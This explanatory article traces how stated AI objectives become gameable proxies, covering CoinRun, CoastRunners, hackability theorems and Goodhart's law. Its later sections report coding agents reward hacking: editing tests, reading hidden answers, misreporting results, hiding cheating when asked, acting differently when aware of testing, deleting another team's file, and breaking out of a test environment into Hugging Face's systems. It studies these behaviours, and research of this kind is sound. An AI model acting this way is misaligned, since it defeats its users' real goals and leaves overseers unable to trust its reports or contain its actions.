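# How objectives stated in natural language become proxies in trained AI systems

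## What happens to an objective between the words and the trained system?

An objective, in artificial intelligence, is an outcome that people want a system to bring about. They usually express it in ordinary language, such as "win the game", "answer the customer's question" or "write code that works". Engineers then train a neural network to do this, rather than programming the behaviour line by line. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training the network acts, something scores what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The trained network often does what people wanted. Sometimes it competently does something else, because it has learned to pursue a proxy, which is something that went together with the desired outcome in training but can later diverge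 from it.

People use the word "objective" loosely for four things. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to bring about, whether or not they have put it into words. The *stated objective* is the sentence or document in which they express it. The *rewarded objective* is what the scores or examples used in training favour. The *learned goal* is the outcome that best predicts the trained system's behaviour, including in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses only three categories: the designers' "wishes", the "blueprint" they build from, and the "behaviour" that results. It has no separate category for the stated objective, which usually comes between the wishes and the blueprint.

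### Collect the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. The character starts at the left end of a level, and the coin is beside a wall at the right end, with enemies and obstacles in between. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen, and the game has become a stock example in the field.

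The agent (the system that acts in the game) is meant to get the coin, wherever the coin is. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) gives the aim as "collect the coin while dodging enemies and obstacles", which leaves out the "wherever". Human readers fill it in, because anyone who has played such a game knows that the coin is the goal and its position is incidental, but nothing in the training process supplies that knowledge.

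Next, the programmers replace the sentence with a rule for awarding points. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Dodging enemies is half of the stated objective, but under this rule it matters only because an agent that dies on the way never reaches the coin.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for turning such points into behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns from scratch when to run a heater. The state is the current room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward, a number that scores each step, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature fluctuates.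 Over many rounds of trial and error, actions that led to reward become more probable, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In CoinRun every term but one is zero, so an agent that reaches the coin at step T collects 10γᵀ. If γ is below 1, that figure shrinks as T grows. The scores therefore favour a fast agent over a slow one, although the sentence did not mention speed. Turning words into scores can add things as well as lose them.

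The adjustment of the parameters relies on gradient descent. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates how a tiny change would affect some measure of error, moves the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Reinforcement learning uses the same calculus to climb towards higher reward, and its simplest update rule is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for what was on the screen, a for the action the agent took, and π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave that action. G is the discounted reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the same action more likely in the same situation. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate method that restrains how far the policy moves in one update but has the same basic components.

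This training rule uses a screen, an action and a numerical score, but not the sentence stating the objective. If someone changed "collect the coin" to "touch the wall", or deleted it, but kept the scores the same, training would produce the same agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the stated objective influences the trained system only through the people who read it and write the scoring rule.

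The last step is from the scores to the learned goal. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same scores as one that heads for the end. The update rule therefore cannot favour either policy on the basis of reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents mostly ran on to the end.

Saying that an agent "has the goal of reaching the end" is a claim about its behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to represent the goal or "desire" it. The definition can therefore be applied without inspecting the network, but it could easily become uninformative. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that on a loose enough reading even a bottle cap has an objective, namely behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing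 a goal to a system is informative only if it predicts what the system will do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-objective" for a goal that a system represents internally and uses to search among possible actions. A learned goal may be a mesa-objective, but need not be.

### Where language models differ

The CoinRun agent started with random parameters and was never trained on language. A language model's first training phase, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. In the process, it learns much of what people mean by "coin", "steal" or "helpful". Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training the existing network on narrower data or with new scores.

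Lambert sets out how reinforcement learning changes in this setting. The state is the prompt, the text the model receives. The action is the whole response, and the reward is usually one number for all of it. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

with β fixing how strongly the old behaviour holds the new one back. Part of the rewarded objective is thus to go on resembling the model that came out of the earlier phases, whatever that model was like.

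No simple program can measure helpfulness the way a game counts coins, so developers need a grader, meaning a person, program or model that scores the system's output. In the classic method, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give the preferred response a higher score. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the system on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, then trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The reward model is already a proxy for helpfulness, because it predicts what certain people preferred in a sample of comparisons.

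In this setting the stated objective can itself affect the system's behavior, most directly as a prompt. The instruction is then part of the policy's input, but other parts of the input can override it. Shah and colleagues asked Gopher, an early DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for any unknown values. Their prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, along with ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" In all ten examples the computer had asked the user a question before answering, and the model followed that pattern instead of the written instruction.

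Developers also write longer specifications. The best-known is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out principles for how the model should behave. Such a document can serve as training text or as instructions to a grader. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains a template for grading, in which a model receives the complete constitution, a prompt and several candidate responses. The model writes two or three sentences explaining which response is best by the constitution's principles, then gives that response's number.

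Rubrics are more piecemeal. A rubric is a list of checkable requirements for a response, and in the scheme that *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, a grading model marks each requirement pass or fail and the reward is the fraction passed:

s(x, y) = (number of criteria that response y to prompt x passes) / m

for a rubric of m criteria. Suppose there are five criteria and a response passes four. It earns 0.8, and it earns 0.8 whether the failed item was a missing heading or a dangerous instruction. Developers can attach weights to fix this particular problem, but then the weights are a further judgement that the original sentence did not contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as one mathematical object at different levels of detail: a constitution is a general prior over criteria, and a rubric for a single prompt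 is what that prior becomes once the prompt is known. On this picture there are several translations between the document and the score, and something can go missing in each.

The grader can now understand the written objective, but the update rule for the model in training has not changed. It still uses a prompt, a response and a score, so the grader's understanding of the constitution affects the model only through the scores. If the grader cannot tell correct answers from convincing ones, the scores will favour convincing ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, lists this among the risks of fine-tuning on feedback. Training on the text of the specification is the exception, because the parameters then change in response to the words. But that training directly rewards the model for predicting the words, which it can do well without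 following the rules they state.

### Where the error enters

Two kinds of failure have standard names, and the four stages show where each begins.

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, occurs when a flaw in the rewarded objective lets a system score well without achieving the intended objective. The error arises before the system learns, either when the designers put their intention into words or when someone turns the words into scores. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the training feedback was correct. This error arises when the system learns a goal from the scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It describes the specification as wrong in the first case and underspecified in the second, so that several goals fit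 the training data but differ elsewhere. An agent that gets stuck or acts aimlessly in an unfamiliar setting has also failed, but this is not goal misgeneralisation because the agent is not pursuing a goal.

Two older terms make a similar distinction. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues introduced it, is the problem of making the objective a trained system optimises match the training objective.

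Researchers do not apply the terms "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" consistently. *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a small test on more than ten people who work on alignment full time. They read about a coding system whose reviewers always judged its work correctly in training and which later forced humans to approve useless code. A majority called this outer misalignment. They then read the same scenario with one added detail, that the system had been deceiving its reviewers from the start, and almost all of them called it inner misalignment.

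The post suggests a more workable test, which is whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. CoinRun shows why the test is limited to the actual training data. Suppose the programmers had awarded the ten points for reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin. That rule would be a flawed specification, but every training level would have produced the same scores, and so the same agent. A commenter on the post makes the general point that a reward nobody gave in training cannot have influenced the trained model. The definitions above follow this test, so both versions of CoinRun count as goal misgeneralisation.

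Some failures are still hard to classify as either goal misgeneralisation or specification gaming. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful requests. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer to harmless questions" would have earned nearly the same scores, and the model learned the broader goal, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who labelled the training data to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If they therefore preferred harmful answers to refusals, the feedback was bad and the case is specification gaming. A researcher who worked on InstructGPT told Shah's team that labellers probably disagreed, with some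 preferring the harmful answer and others not. The published evidence fits either explanation, or a mix of both. The difference matters in practice because more varied training prompts would address the first problem, while the second calls for different instructions to the labellers.

### Named goals, invariants and survival

Nobody had written down the coin agent's learned goal as an aim, although it can be stated in English as "reach the right-hand end". Whether a goal is "named" depends on where one looks for the name, so this reference distinguishes three senses of the word. The distinction is its own and not standard usage.

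People may have a word for a trained agent's goal even if the agent does not. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. The gem and the old target share a colour that English speakers call yellow, but the training involved no text and the agent could not have used the word. A network might also respond to a blend of edges and colours that no language has a word for.

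Developers can also name a goal in the training text. They do this when they fine-tune a model on documents saying that the assistant declines to help with theft, whether or not the model acts on that goal. A principle that appears only in the grader's instructions does not count as named, because the model being trained does not receive those instructions.

Finally, the model itself may state the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment, users mentioned whether they liked or disliked an argument, and the model's assessment agreed with them 80% of the time. A model that explained its praise by saying "you told me you liked it" would have named what it was doing, but it might be unable to. The same document allows for factors that drive a model's output and that the model cannot put into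 words, although researchers could detect them with a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Sycophancy could therefore be unnamed in this third sense, even though it has a name in English and appears in plenty of training text. A model can also state a goal that does not guide it.

An *unnamed goal* is a goal that fits the training data but has not been put into words. Depending on the sense, this means that nobody has expressed it, that it appears in no text, or that the model has not expressed it.

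Many of the candidates are *invariants*, properties common to all rewarded training episodes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" always earn the same reward. A system optimises an invariant if it keeps bringing it about after circumstances change, for instance by heading for red objects once the doors are blue. Not every invariant can become a goal. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic on the habits of a woman who met her friends in restaurants. If every rewarded booking was for a restaurant, then booking a restaurant and the absence of a pandemic are both invariants. The assistant can keep booking restaurants, but it cannot affect whether there is a pandemic, even though its good results may have depended on there not being one.

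A goal *survives training* if it still drives the system's behaviour when training ends. Some goals are removed before then. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent first learned to chop down nearly all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time, and finally learned to leave enough standing for the others to grow back. Further training had removed the goal of chopping indiscriminately. If the researchers had stopped training while that goal still drove the agent's behaviour, it would have survived, because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a system's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training is over.

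## How can a system satisfy the stated objective and miss its purpose?

In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other players. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with a well-run race.

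The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% more points on average than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The researchers' goal for the boat, "finish the race ahead of the others", was sound, but they used the game's points as a stand-in for it. The boat earned points without ever finishing the race, so it did not meet even the literal wording of the goal. King Midas's mistake was in the wording itself. He asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to metal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "specification gaming" for both kinds of error, because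 its "specification" covers everything that defines the task, including the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment.

### Two cases from Krakovna's list

By April 2020, Krakovna's group at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of systems that satisfied the stated objective but missed its purpose. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is well off the table when the brick sits on top of another. Lifting and placing a brick is difficult, so the arm flipped the red brick over instead, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

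A reader of *Specification gaming* asked why the arm had not put the upturned red brick on the blue one, where its bottom face would have been even higher. Krakovna replied in a comment that the post had described the score loosely. The arm received a fixed bonus for grasping the red brick once its bottom face was more than 3 cm up, so extra height would not have raised the score.

Engineers call such a bonus a shaping reward. It pays the agent for steps on the way to a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. Krakovna and colleagues put the boat's targets in the same category. Shaping is safe if the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form

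γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures how far along the task is and γ is the discount factor. Added up over an episode, all but the first and last terms cancel, so a boat that loops back to where it started gains nothing by the loop. The targets in CoastRunners paid out again on every lap.

In another case, the designers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They trained a reward model on people's judgements of the agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula for grasping. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding it. Using human judgements meant that the designers didn't have to define "grasp", but the people judging still had to see whether a grasp had happened.

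### Are these just bugs?

An engineer could reasonably object that these are ordinary, fixable mistakes. The Lego score could have required the red brick to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one. Some of the examples on the list are plainly bugs. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a simulator error that would not exist in the real world. And if an experiment is meant to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, an agent that finds a loophole has passed the test, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

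They reply that the bug matters less than the false assumption that let the agent exploit it. The robot's designers assumed that the simulated physics was right. The designers of a system for routing city traffic might similarly assume, without realizing it, that the road network's software has no security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one. More complex tasks leave room for more such assumptions. Better algorithms also find intricate solutions that weaker ones miss, so a score that worked well for years can fail when someone trains a stronger agent on it.

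The objection is right about almost any single case but much less convincing about the whole list, because someone has to notice a fault before they can repair it. Anyone could see that the boat was on fire, but the people judging the robot hand approved of what it did. A surprising solution is also not necessarily a faulty one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the flipped brick, and admit that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

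### When a proxy is safe to optimise

If designers kept repairing a score, would they eventually reach one that no agent could game? In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question an exact form. Take two reward functions, one for what people want and one for the proxy, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

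J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true objective are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score while making the true result worse. They are unhackable if no two policies allow this. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true objective ranks one higher, as long as it never ranks them in the opposite order.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares more about some rooms than others but only tells the robot to clean the house, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned.

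| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 | True value if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The proxy always ranks cleaning more rooms above cleaning fewer. This is safe if the kitchen is worth 2, because even the least valuable pair of rooms (2.5) is worth more than the most valuable single room (2). If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, but the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned. The owner's preference changes once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, and the instruction "clean the house" doesn't specify whether it is.

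Leaving rooms out of the score also makes some proxies hackable but not others. If the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a designer can omit details if together they matter no more than each detail that remains.

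So far the robot either cleans a room or does not, but a stochastic policy can leave that choice to chance, which changes the result. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Any useful proxy that simplifies the true reward, even slightly, is therefore hackable.

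In the safe case of the cleaning robot example, where the kitchen is worth 2, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and delivers a value of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten, scores 1.1 and delivers a value of 1.15. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner should prefer the first.

The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum. For each action in each state, the frequency with which a policy takes that action, with later occasions counting for less, is multiplied by the reward for it, and the results are added. A policy is then a list of frequencies, and a reward function is a set of weights on that list. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change to the frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. A robot that can adjust its probabilities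 can always make that change, but a robot restricted to whole rooms may be unable to. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not solve the problem. But if the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

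This is a strong theorem, but it relies on a definition that the paper itself calls "arguably too strict." One bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy that does badly on the proxy and very well in reality is little cause for concern. The paper notes that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Still, the theorem implies that engineers can't make a score safe just by repairing it, unless it ends up ranking every possible policy as people would. Otherwise, safety has to come from limiting which policies the system can reach or how strongly training optimizes the score.

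### Why a proxy can help first and harm later

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the popular version combines.

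The mildest failure is regressional. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scorers will be partly good and partly lucky, so they will be somewhat worse than their scores suggest. This happens with every inexact measure. Extremal failures occur because very high scores come from unusual situations, where the measure may no longer track the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In a causal failure, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by editing them. An adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

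The boat fits the extremal pattern, since points and progress go together in ordinary races and the lagoon is very different from one. The robot hand is closer to a causal failure, because it changed what the judges saw without moving the object.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why performance often improves before it collapses. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies described above. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this raises both. Eventually the point reaches a face of the shape and can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever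 direction still improves the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

A made-up example shows how training can first raise and then lower the quality users want. Suppose a writing assistant has one unit of effort for each answer. A unit of accuracy takes one unit of effort, and a unit of polish takes half a unit. Users want only accuracy, but the grader's score is accuracy plus polish. Training starts with both at zero and raises them equally, which is the direction of steepest increase in the score, until the effort runs out with each at two-thirds. The score is then 1.33. It can still rise, because each unit of accuracy given up frees enough effort for two units of polish. If training continues to the end, the score reaches 2, with polish at 2 and accuracy at 0.

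Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They paired true rewards with proxies at various distances from them and gradually increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. They also cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who found the same curve in the performance of language models trained against a reward model. The curve was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more data.

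The geometry suggests stopping training early as a remedy. If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. In the writing example, where the angle is 45 degrees, the rule stops training exactly when the effort runs out. In the experiments, it prevented every fall in true reward. But the rule is pessimistic, and on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

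It also needs the angle between "be helpful" and what a reward model scores as helpful, which nobody knows. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds on this difficulty to argue that developers can never fully translate their intentions into a formal objective, that the point where optimisation turns harmful cannot be located in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on how far developers optimise it. The premise about translation is hard to dispute. The paper's further claim, that a severe breakdown is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, has less support. Four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in true reward, although they used tiny random worlds, which are weak evidence about large language models in either direction.

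### Coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result by running tests. The designers' objective is something like "write a program that solves this problem", but the model is scored on whether its program passes the tests. The US standards agency NIST points out that developers have to design such training tasks carefully, or models will converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

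*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests for this gap. It gives agents programming problems in an environment where they can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the file that contains the tests. It looks for cheating with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge caught unambiguous cases very well, and the hidden tests added little, which is slightly surprising because hidden tests are the traditional defence.

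Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents longer tasks with tools, where they can skip verification steps, pick up answers from nearby files or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. Across 13 models, it found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Rates are much higher on cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under the ordinary prompt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. Models that cheated searched the internet for published solutions or read the secret answer from the evaluation system's files.

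The same study tested whether stating the objective more fully would help. One prompt told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. A harsher one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of that fall may be due to clearer instructions, since web searching could reasonably count as allowed when the prompt doesn't forbid it. But eight models still passed by cheating under the harshest prompt, despite its explicit rules. Four cheated more when warned, and the method shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

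*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reproduces earlier, less encouraging figures that the evaluator METR published in June 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "please do not reward hack" added. When the prompt asked the models to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. These models could read the instructions, so the explanation for the boat, which received no instructions in words, does not apply to them.

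Unlike the boat, which OpenAI trained on the score it gamed, a model under evaluation is not learning from the test's score. When it writes the expected answers into its program, it is acting on a goal it learned in earlier training, perhaps "make the checks pass". As with InstructGPT's advice on stealing, this could be specification gaming, if that training rewarded cheats, or goal misgeneralisation, if it did not. The model might also be working out what a grader will accept. Evaluators call all of these "reward hacking", and the rates they report do not distinguish between them.

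Evaluators also cannot rely on asking models whether they cheated. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number as five frontier models, tested on cybersecurity tasks.

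Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or far more than 16, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

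### The December 2026 figures

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, ran the story under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

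*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of whether AI agents cheat. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a file store shared by several software teams. One agent met that objective by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

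OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, InternetUA reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

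These results are independent, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so developers cannot simply have trained on them. They show that capable models do not inevitably cheat often, because some of the most capable models tested rarely cheated in the same situations where others did more than half the time.

The averages show less about where the remaining cheating occurs. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a different test on Fable 5.2 soon after its release and found somewhat similar unevenness. The model almost never cheated in most environments but did so often in two of them, for an average of about 10%. Opus 5.5 averaged about 30%. Gray Swan found equal rates for the two models, so either the ranking or the size of the gap depends heavily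 on which temptations the testers choose. Anthropic similarly warns that differences between models' rates in its own audits may partly reflect a failure to find the set-up most likely to make each one misbehave.

A low rate might also mean that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, peralice added a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate dropped to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may instead have simply made clear what kind of conduct the model's users cared about. But if awareness of testing explains the drop, a test that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

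Cheating can also be hard to detect. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2 described its solutions so reasonably. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. It improved mainly by taking fewer recognisable, clearly separable shortcuts. A developer who trains against the shortcuts that graders can identify should expect roughly that result, whether or not the model is any closer to the intended objective.

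Most of these tests also give a task to a single agent, while companies increasingly deploy agents in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The effect carried over to new problems where the record of submissions was empty. There, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

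## How can the learned goal be wrong when every reward was right?

The boat in CoastRunners went wrong because its score didn't reward progress in the race. Langosco and colleagues looked for failures that a flawed score couldn't explain. In three games, they rewarded the intended goal in every training level, trained agents until they played well, and then changed one feature of the levels. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

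The games come from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level mostly ran past it when it was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often, and a larger share helped further. When Shah's team repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* with the training coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

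An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it, because the coin often lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often agents touched a coin they could not see. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often when they could see it, so the coin still had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they seem to have collected coins purely by accident.

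In the maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters later put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at varying positions within a region near the corner. The larger this region was, the better the agents did in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was an unreliable guide even in training.

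Keys and Chests shows that the proxy can be a step towards the intended objective. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

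### What was the CoinRun agent heading for?

The goals "reach the end of the level", "go to the wall" and "move right" all predict the same behaviour in an ordinary CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by examining the agent's actor, which chooses its actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses that estimate to determine whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

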